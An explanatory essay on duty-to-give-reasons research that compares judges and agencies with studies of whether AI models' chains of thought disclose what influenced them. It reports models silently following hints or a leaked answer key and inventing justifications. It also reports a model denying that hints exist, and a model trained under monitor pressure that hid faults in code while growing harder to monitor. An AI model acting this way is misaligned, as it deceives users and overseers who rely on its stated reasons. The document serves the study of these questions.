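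Students apparently cannot stand in for judges in experiments, which makes the question harder to settle. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compares how 91 students from elite US law schools and 31 federal judges decided the same case. The students' decisions followed the law rather than their sympathies, and the judges' decisions did the opposite. This is a reason not to assume that results from shoppers and undergraduates carry over to judges, or that experience cures bias.

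A Chinese experiment found nearly the reverse of the American one, in which judges wrote about a precedent that had not visibly moved them. Judges in China may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most say in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that it had a significant influence on the judges they tested. These judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes and usually read the cases first, yet they rarely mentioned precedent when they explained their decisions. In both countries the opinions followed the local rules about what a judge may give as a reason. This matters for anyone designing a duty to give reasons, because decision-makers can also learn from a list of acceptable reasons which ones to leave out.

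Legal training may even make a biased decision easier to defend. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed that legally irrelevant facts could sway Chinese judges and showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. Rachlinski and Wistrich, who reviewed the wider research, still rate judges as excellent decision-makers on the whole and note that they sometimes resist errors that ordinary adults make. Researchers have since run similar experiments on AI models.

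### Does writing reasons help anyway?

Even if people leave out what moved them, knowing that they will have to explain themselves might improve their decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that this helps only under particular conditions. People think harder and more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how the decision was reached, and have a legitimate reason for asking. People who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves mostly look for arguments in their own favour.

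A trial judge who expects an appeal meets several of these conditions, provided she hasn't made up her mind before she starts writing. Judges often describe a draft opinion that "won't write", meaning that the argument for the result they had in mind fails when they try to write it out, and they have to change the result. This is plausible, but it relies on judges' reports of their own mental processes, which Nisbett and Wilson warned against trusting.

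Liu tested it on 145 judges in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. They read about a woman robbed by three men. She chased their motorcycle in her car to get her money back and hit it, and one of the men later died. The judges decided whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and committed manslaughter. Half of them also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with separately. The bribe had no bearing on self-defence. Some judges decided at once, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding.

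| Before deciding, the judges | Average sentence, no mention of a bribe | Average sentence, bribe mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| did nothing further | 0.74 years | 2.04 years |
| wrote their reasons | 0.62 years | 0.96 years |
| waited one minute | 0.65 years | 0.98 years |

Among judges who decided at once, the bribe added 1.3 years to the average sentence. Among those who wrote their reasons first, it added about four months, which could be due to chance. To check whether writing had made judges less sensitive to every fact, Liu used a second case in which the extra fact was that the defendant had offended before, which Chinese law requires judges to consider. Writing did not reduce the effect of that fact.

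This is good evidence for the duty, but each group had only about 25 judges, and the statistical test of whether writing had reduced the bias was only marginally significant. The one-minute wait also worked about as well as writing, which counts against the view that written reasons have a special power. Liu argues that writing helps by making judges deliberate. If so, a reader cannot tell from the finished opinion whether the judge deliberated.

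In another of Liu's experiments, judges who wrote their reasons before deciding a compensation claim kept closer to the law than judges who gave the verdict first. Telling judges that law students would discuss their anonymised decisions made no detectable difference. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's view that having an audience is not enough to improve decisions.

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of the study, also reports that judges' biases grew stronger when they delegated the writing to someone else, as many American judges do to their law clerks. This should worry courts where assistants draft the opinions. A judge who delegates the writing misses the chance to discover, while writing, that the argument doesn't hold up, and instead receives a competent defence of a first impression.

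Almost three-quarters of the Zhejiang judges who answered a question about their own practice claimed that their emotions never influenced their decisions or did so only in extreme circumstances.

### What happened after courts sent decisions back

Agencies write most of their reasons with lawyers' help after deciding what they want to do, so Liu's findings may not apply to them. But a court can make them reconsider. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, followed decisions that federal appeal courts sent back to agencies in the 1980s. In about 40% of these cases, the challengers eventually obtained major changes in the agency's position. That is a substantial share, given that in theory the agency only has to explain its decision better. It is hard to know how many of these changes to credit to the courts, since some agencies would have changed course anyway after an election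 or new evidence.

The other 60% are equally ambiguous. An agency that keeps its policy may have reconsidered and found that it was right the first time, or its lawyers may only have defended the same decision better. *Morgan* shows how difficult it can be to tell which. According to the dissent, the Secretary's second order kept the first one's cost findings almost unchanged, down to the fourth decimal place, although he had approved higher fees in 1937 because business conditions had changed. Frankfurter was satisfied that the Secretary had weighed those changes and still thought the old fees right for the earlier years. In the same opinion, Frankfurter laid down a rule that kept lawyers in later cases from asking the official whether he had really reconsidered.

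A remand probably achieves more when the court identifies what is missing. In 2016 the Supreme Court sent three cases about race and jury selection, including Flowers, back to state courts to reconsider in light of a recent ruling, without pointing to any error in the earlier decisions. All three courts reinstated those decisions.

### Does the duty slow government down?

The *Morgan* litigation had lasted eleven years by the 1941 ruling, and the Supreme Court had heard it four times. Critics of arbitrary-and-capricious review argue that fear of such litigation makes agencies spend years building a record to defend their rules in court, or give up on new rules altogether. Lawyers call this ossification, which Rosenbaum's *Arbitrary Arbitrariness Review* defines as the inhibiting of agency action.

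The best-known evidence comes from NHTSA, the agency in the seatbelt case. Mashaw and Harfst (1990), in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, argued that after courts overturned some of its early standards, NHTSA shifted from writing safety rules to ordering recalls of defective cars, which were easier to defend in court but did less for safety. If they are right, the harm from court review is mainly that some rules are never proposed, which a count of court cases will not show.

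Studies of larger datasets have mostly found less of a slowdown. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined four decades of Interior Department rules and found little sign that the department had lost its ability to issue many rules or to issue them reasonably quickly. Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, followed rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995 and found that in most cases the agency still achieved what it wanted. Pierce, a prominent critic of intensive review, replied to the Yackees that most Interior Department rules are minor and attract no serious opposition, and that the delay affects the few important and expensive ones.

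Both sides may be right about the rules they studied. A routine regulation needs little defence, while a costly one attracts well-funded opponents who will search the explanation for gaps. The duty then takes the most effort in decisions where mistakes would do the most harm, which is roughly where one would want the effort to go. The delay can still do harm, especially if the rule would have saved lives.

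Rosenbaum also cites Nielson's argument that agencies benefit from being able to issue "sticky regulations" that their successors cannot quickly undo. But she worries that judges can use the duty to obstruct policies they dislike. The Fifth Circuit relied heavily on the Supreme Court's DACA ruling to stop the Biden administration from ending a programme that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico, a decision the Supreme Court reversed in 2022. Rosenbaum still thinks that the DACA ruling, properly applied, makes agencies more open about the political reasons for changing a policy.

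### What an unfaithful reason is good for

Before *Batson*, a prosecutor could strike a juror and give no reason. A defendant who suspected racism had to prove a pattern of exclusion across many other cases. Under *Batson*, the prosecutor in *Flowers* had to explain why he struck Carolyn Wright, and the defence could check his claims against the transcript. One was false, and another applied equally to white candidates he had accepted. The reasons were useful to Flowers even though the Court concluded that they had not motivated the prosecutor.

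The duty also makes some decisions harder to carry out. An official whose real motive would be unacceptable has to find an acceptable reason that fits the facts, and sometimes none exists. Ross wanted a citizenship question but could not order one without explanation. His staff spent months looking for an agency that would ask for the data, and their emails and drafts left a record of the search.

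The duty achieves much less when the facts would support either outcome. In Sommers and Norton's experiment, for example, participants could find a real drawback in either candidate. Having to give reasons would protect the care-allowance applicant from a refusal on absurd grounds, and perhaps from a hasty refusal if the caseworker wrote the reasons before deciding, but not from a refusal prompted by her surname.

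## Do AI models state the reasons that moved them?

Sommers and Norton varied a prospective juror's race and then looked for race in the reasons people gave for striking him. Researchers run much the same test on language models. This is easier in one respect, because a model can answer the same question twice with no memory of the first attempt. In most of these experiments, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it.

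### How the hint experiment works

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that favours a different answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and discard the rest.
4. They read the chain of thought in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

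Suppose a model answers 100 questions, switches to the professor's answer on 40 of them and mentions the professor in 10 of those 40. Its score is 25%. The other 60 questions do not count because the hint did not change the model's answer, so there was no influence to report.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they first gave a model sample questions whose correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often then chose the option in that position. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models argued for that answer in detail, and accuracy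 fell by as much as 36%.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended the experiment to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint on exam questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

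### Twelve models and two ways of counting

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young left one hint out of the main comparison because it only changed the order of the options, which seldom worked and added no text for a model to cite. With the other five hints, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

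Young counted acknowledgements in two ways. The first used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. The second searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and had three other models vote on the cases where the search found nothing.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and vote |
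|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two counts differ most for the professor. Nearly every chain of thought named the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified the argument as relying on the professor's view in only about half the cases. A judge who summarises one side's argument and then claims to decide on another ground would produce the same gap. The count of reliance is therefore the better measure of faithfulness, although it depends on one model's classification of another model's text.

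By that count, scores for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two methods, but some models changed position considerably. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came seventh with 68.3% on one count and first with 98.9% on the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported for it. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were plainer, that the developer may have updated the model, and that the new standard for an acknowledgement was looser. A company could not use its own percentage to show that its model is more candid than a competitor's unless both had used the same hints and counting method.

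Models were far more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was a stolen answer key than when it was a professor's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer. Young tentatively suggests that this is because developers train models to flag wrongdoing. Cornish and Rogers (2025), whose work Young summarises, found an even sharper contrast on a set of logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In a council office, most influences on a model would be innocuous, such as a previous refusal on the file or a senior colleague's opinion, and models mentioned this kind least.

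The percentages cover only the cases where a hint worked. Across all runs with these five hints, the model followed the hint without acknowledging it about one time in ten, by the stricter count.

### What the reader of the answer sees

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought and then an answer, and many users see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) went back to the same experiment and searched each text separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, such words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in hardly any.

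Some of these figures are rough because the search terms included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in ordinary reasoning about an exam question. The search probably counted some chains of thought as acknowledging a hint when they did not. Much of the failure to mention hints in the answers can also be explained by the format the models were asked to use. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, never mentioned a hint in any of its 819 answers, but the instructions were to "select exactly one answer", and most answers from the models that mentioned hints least often were a single letter, with no reasons given at all.

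Even so, the chain of thought often contained something a user would have wanted to know. On an anatomy question, the model Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out that the answer was A, because the right main airway is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left. It then noted that the answer key listed C and wrote "I'll go with C". The user received only "C". An auditor who can read the chain of thought is in the position of the court in the census case, which found what the Secretary's memo had left out in the internal emails.

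### Leaving out a cue and inventing an argument

Young also read more than 60 cases closely. One included a hint that, according to an answer key obtained without authorisation, diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral crusts on a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option, a higher risk of infection. But its answer to the user argued for the hinted option, using reasoning that had not appeared in the chain of thought. According to the answer, diabetics pass more urine, so the urine is more dilute and leaves fewer minerals to form a crust.

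An auditor would catch this failure in a different way from an omitted hint. A urologist can check the medical argument about dilute urine, and someone with access to the chain of thought can see that the model produced the argument only after settling on the answer. If a model leaves out a cue and otherwise gives true and relevant reasons, only a counterfactual test will reveal the omission.

Suppose a senior official has put a note on the care-allowance file recommending refusal, and the model follows it. If the refusal letter cites only the applicant's cooking and shopping, its reasons are accurate and adequate but not faithful. If it also says she has regained her strength since the spring, and nothing in the file supports that, the reasons are inaccurate too. Her lawyer can discover this by reading the file, but if nobody checks, the invented claim may do more harm than the omission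 because it gives the reader another reason to accept the refusal.

Models sometimes go further and deny that a hint influenced them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave the hinted answer. That statement is about the question's contents, so anyone who has the question can show that it is false.

It is harder to say whether a model leaves things out deliberately, though the applicant would be equally badly informed either way. In one chain of thought, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would not state that option D was false, "to avoid confusion". Young treats this as direct evidence that the model planned what to conceal. But Young thinks most of the omissions probably occur because developers reward models for correct final answers and give them no incentive to carry everything over from the chain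 of thought.

### Do the written steps do any work?

In the hint experiment, researchers change the question and let the model write its own reasoning. Turpin and colleagues' models gave different answers to similar questions while writing reasoning that did not mention the difference. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought) explains that the answers therefore cannot have depended on the written reasoning alone.

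Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the reasoning more directly by altering it. One question described an imaginary people of whom 30% own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written steps mattered in this case, because the model followed them to a wrong answer even though the question still contained the right figure.

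A model's written reasoning sometimes hardly affects its answer. When Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short at various points, the answer changed more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, which the model could usually answer without any written reasoning. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, and had another model reword it, which made little difference. These results suggest that the model was not using the extra text merely as time for hidden calculation, or encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

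Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested when a model's reasoning steps begin to affect its answer. They took questions that a small model had answered correctly in three or more steps, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The error led Google's Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, where its accuracy was highest, compared with 22.3% on general exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning puzzles. In the other cases, the model ignored or corrected the error.

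The kind of error also varied between these sets of questions, so Jia and Mu ran further comparisons. When they changed only numbers, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of the school maths cases and 64.5% of the long arithmetic cases. Within the general exam, the rate was 7.5% on high-school psychology and 53.7% on facts about the world. A second model, from Meta, showed the same pattern. A third, trained specifically for reasoning, followed errors much less often.

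The exact figure for the puzzles is doubtful, because two people who checked a random sample of the results found 24%, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The rate was still higher than for the other two sets. All three models were very small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

If the pattern holds for larger models, it creates a problem for anyone who monitors a chain of thought. On an easy question, the text may have little to do with the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. On a hard question, the text is more likely to affect the answer, but so are any mistakes in it.

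Jia and Mu measured difficulty by how often a model gets the right answer, which nobody can calculate for a question such as whether someone needs "substantial help". An auditor could still use their method by changing "she cooks her own meals" to "her daughter cooks for her" in the model's reasoning about the care allowance and checking whether the recommendation changes. If it does not, the sentence about cooking was probably not supporting the refusal. If it does, the cooking mattered, but the surname may have mattered too. Jia and Mu likewise caution that they tested whether the reasoning text affects the answer, not whether it correctly reports how the model reached that answer.

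### Is an omission a failure?

Researchers disagree about how worrying these results are. Barez and colleagues, the most sceptical, argue that a chain of thought is faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps actually affect the answer and it discloses all the relevant causes. That standard covers adequacy as well as faithfulness, and they find that models often fall short of it even without hints. For example, a model may wrongly calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length of 13 to work out the perimeter without acknowledging the correction. In another experiment they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by recalling sums of similar numbers. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

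They think this happens because a model performs many computations at once, and a single line of argument can describe only part of them. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, likewise argues that researchers should treat the written text as only a partial view of the reasoning. Barez and colleagues would keep chains of thought, which improve accuracy and help people follow and check an answer, but they object to treating them as sufficient evidence of how a model decided. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought presented them as a way of understanding the model.

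Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that a chain of thought compresses what happens inside a model but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if every readable account has to leave things out, an account that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They gave three small models hints on school science and general knowledge questions. In at least 80% of cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought did not mention it. They then applied other tests to those chains of thought.

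One test was to let the model try again. If it left out the hint only because it was summarising, it should sometimes include the hint on another attempt. One of the three models did. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of this model's 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90%. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%. These two seldom mentioned hints in data tags or in marks beside the options, however often they tried.

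Another test measured whether the hint influenced the answer through the written reasoning. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the researchers could mix questions with chains of thought from different runs:

- The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer rises when they add the hint but keep the chain of thought that the model wrote without it.
- The indirect effect is how much it rises when they remove the hint but keep the chain of thought that the model wrote under its influence.

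Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% without any hint, 40% with the hint and the old reasoning, and 35% with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor's hint in all three small models on every set of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The hint changed the reasoning, which helped change the answer, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

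The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of a hint found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They therefore repeated some of their other tests on chains of thought that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

There is good evidence that a chain of thought can affect an answer without mentioning the hint behind it. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the chain of thought affects the answer at all, but it gives little reassurance to someone who has to rely on the text. If a professor's opinion tilts an argument towards B, and the argument then leads the model to B, the reader sees the case for B but not the opinion that shaped it. Courts also accept incomplete reasons, as Lord Brown did when the planning inspector left out minor considerations, but a hint that reversed the answer was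 not minor, and a reader would expect the model to mention it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defends chains of thought on more practical grounds. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the text contains enough information to catch a model doing something its developers would not want. The hints in earlier experiments were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR gave models competition maths problems they could not solve, with clues that took some effort to work out. One clue was an email exchange implying that the answer was four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta.

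When a clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, the models nearly always showed their work. Among 21,272 such attempts, METR found only three in which a model may have neither mentioned the clue nor set out the steps for solving it. This standard is generous, because a model that wrote out the calculation would pass even if it claimed to have dreamed of the numbers. The results on the stricter question of whether the model mentioned the clue were unreliable even for complex clues. The experiment was also artificial, because METR had to instruct the models forcefully to use the clues.

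METR then had another model read the chains of thought and decide whether each answer came from a clue. It caught 99.3% of the answers that did and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not. That may be good enough for finding cases to investigate, but when the behaviour is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If a clue had influenced 10 decisions out of 1,000, the detector would catch nearly all of them and wrongly flag roughly 38 others.

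METR's argument depends on the behaviour being complicated. A model planning to sabotage a piece of software probably has to write down some of the plan, where a monitor can read it. METR concedes that simple influences may leave no trace in the text, and its examples include a model that considers an applicant's race or sex when reviewing a résumé. A model likewise needs no written steps to react to a surname, so METR would disagree with Barez and colleagues much less about the care-allowance applicant than it does about sabotage.

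### From exam questions to judgments

In the hint experiment, a changed answer does not prove that the hint caused the change. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, with no hint either time. It got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second run had included a hint towards the correct answer, a researcher might have counted all 16 as cases of hidden influence. Chen and colleagues made some allowance for guessing, and Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which a model is less likely to reach by luck. Even so, the test is safer for estimating how often a model leaves out influences on its answers than for judging a single answer.

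Tests that plant hints cover only the influences that researchers think of planting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints by looking for contradictions. A model might answer yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and something other than the merits of the question has probably affected the answers, though the contradiction does not show what it was.

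*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) comes closer to a borderline application, because it compares what models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question. It also includes a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The step-by-step reasoning behind opposite answers was about 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching ones, and the changes were mostly confined to the final part. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was the only one whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did. If the same is true of a model's reasoning about a care allowance, nearly the same paragraph could precede a grant or a refusal, and reading it closely would not explain the outcome.

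The hint studies mostly used questions with known answers, but the method needs only a change in the model's answer. Researchers can therefore apply it to models that mark essays, rank job applicants or assess claims. They could give a model the same essay with and without a note of another examiner's mark, then check whether its comments mention the note when the model's mark changes. METR expects that a biased résumé review would leave no trace because such a bias requires so little reasoning, and a similar experiment could test that prediction.

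Such an experiment would have to vary the surname, because a model that usually acknowledges one cue may rarely acknowledge another. In Young's study, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint about the automatic grader in 96.4% of the cases where it followed that hint, but it acknowledged the professor's opinion in 24.2% of the cases where it followed that opinion.

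## Do written reasons become less reliable as models improve?

Many of the models in the hint experiments are much less capable than today's best. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of training give them more control over what they write. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, had expected such problems. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

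### Solving problems without writing the steps

A language model usually computes each small piece of text in a fixed number of internal stages. If a problem needs more stages than that, the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it, as a person does with long division on paper. The written steps are then part of the computation, so a reader can see at least some of what led to the answer. If the internal stages are enough for the whole problem, the model doesn't need to write out any steps. It may write out the real steps, no steps, or steps that had no effect on the answer.

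METR's reassuring result on complex clues depended on this limit, and a clue too complex for one model may be simple for its successor.

Researchers measure the limit of what a model can solve without written steps by how long a person would need for the same problems. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 sets of questions. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The human solving time at which models get about half the questions right had doubled about once a year since 2019.

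*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a larger jump in mathematics. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, earlier models the institute tested could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. These times are estimates, and Redwood used different questions and a different human yardstick, so its three-minute figure is not directly comparable with the institute's. Still, a model that can internally do the equivalent of 40 minutes of a strong student's reasoning may leave an auditor nothing to read.

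*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that lower perplexity improves a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. Developers use perplexity to measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which it learns to do during pretraining on a huge collection of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Some changes to a model's architecture, the arrangement of its internal computations, also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and cites a report that Astra has a "looped" design, which repeats the same internal stages before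 producing the next piece of text.

A developer could decide against a looped design but would find it much harder to give up better pretraining, because that is one of the main ways to make a model more generally capable.

A model that can solve a problem without written steps may not usually do so. But according to OpenAI's safety report on Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to measure and publish such changes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report them to the EU's AI Office.

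In the care-allowance case, this means the model could now do more of the legitimate reasoning, such as reconciling a doctor's letter with a home visit, without writing out the steps. It could always react to a surname without writing that down.

### How much control does a model have over its reasoning text?

A caseworker chooses every word of her refusal letter, but models have had much less control over their chains of thought. This is one reason researchers considered chains of thought informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this control in 13 reasoning models. The researchers took more than 13,000 problems from existing exams and programming tests and added an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write it entirely in lowercase letters.

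*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports how often models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". The models obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model wrote in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind 5% of the time. Models in general followed instructions much better in their answers than in their reasoning.

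Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good attempts so that it makes similar ones more often, also seemed to reduce control. One small model's control fell more than tenfold while it trained this way on maths problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had similar findings in December 2025: longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning had not seriously harmed monitorability.

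OpenAI warned in March that it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase control, and so can training a model on text that other models wrote. This qualifies the March finding but doesn't quite contradict it, because the March result on reinforcement learning came from one small model practising maths, and the November study doesn't rule out training that reduces control. Still, the new finding means nobody can count on further training to keep control low.

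Both studies measure control indirectly. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from misleading an auditor, and a model could have such control without ever using it to mislead anyone. Wang, Low and colleagues call their two measures "imperfect proxies", but conclude from them that models "will become harder to monitor through their CoT as we scale".

The internal emails in the census case were revealing because officials wrote them to get the work done, not to justify it. As models gain control over their chains of thought, an auditor has less reason to treat that text as equally revealing.

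### What happens when training rewards good reasons?

Rewarding a model for giving reasons that a reviewer finds convincing could improve its reasons without improving its decisions. Suppose a council trains a model on 1,000 old applications, and a senior official marks each decision letter out of ten. At the start, the letters average six, and an unfamiliar surname changes the outcome in 30 cases. The model could get better marks by deciding those 30 cases properly, or by keeping all its decisions and writing better letters. The official can't reward the first over the second, because she never sees the letter that the same applicant would have received under another surname. The average might rise to nine while the surname still changes 30 outcomes.

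Agencies that write for a reviewing court face a similar temptation, but training applies that pressure over many thousands of attempts and directly changes the system that makes the next decision.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, criticise an earlier training method that rewarded an explanation if it led another model to the approved answer. They argue that this method measures how well the explanation supports that answer, so it may favour persuasive explanations that leave out the model's biases.

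There is also experimental evidence, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) brings together. It cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues showing that direct pressure on a chain of thought can reshape it. In one of the paper's own experiments, a small model trained under pressure from a monitor often produced faulty programs while its reasoning concealed the faults. A 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent gains from the seemingly safer method of rewarding a model when the monitor judges it correctly instead of favourably. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a bare right-or-wrong signal may give too little guidance on how the reasoning should change.

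Rewards unrelated to a reviewer's approval can also make the text less useful. Developers like short chains of thought because they cost less to produce. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning and had another model rate the result from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* explains that rewarding reasoning for being shorter, more readable or more consistent in style could stop it from reflecting how the model actually reasons.

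OpenAI therefore tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A small amount of accidental grading therefore seems to have done little damage, but this is weak evidence about the effects of grading reasons on purpose.

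Even when developers don't grade a model's chain of thought, they still train the model to write final answers that people like, and the refusal letter is a final answer. If a regulator required legally adequate reasons, developers would presumably train models to write letters that meet the requirement, and the letters would improve whether or not the decisions did.

### Training a model to disclose influences

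Some researchers have tried to reward faithfulness itself. They need a way to score a chain of thought that does not depend on how convincing it is, and counterfactual tests provide one. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, proceed as follows:

1. They add a cue, such as the professor's opinion from the hint experiments, to a question with two possible answers.
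2. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer that the first model gave with the cue, and predicts its answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to be open about the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
5. The researchers train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that did not, then repeat the process.

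A model can't score well by mentioning every cue, because the simulator would then predict changes in the answer that don't occur. The main score is the square root of the share of real influences that the simulator detects multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies. If the simulator detects 80% of the influences and correctly identifies 90% of the uninfluenced answers, the score is about 85%. If it reports an influence every time, the score is zero.

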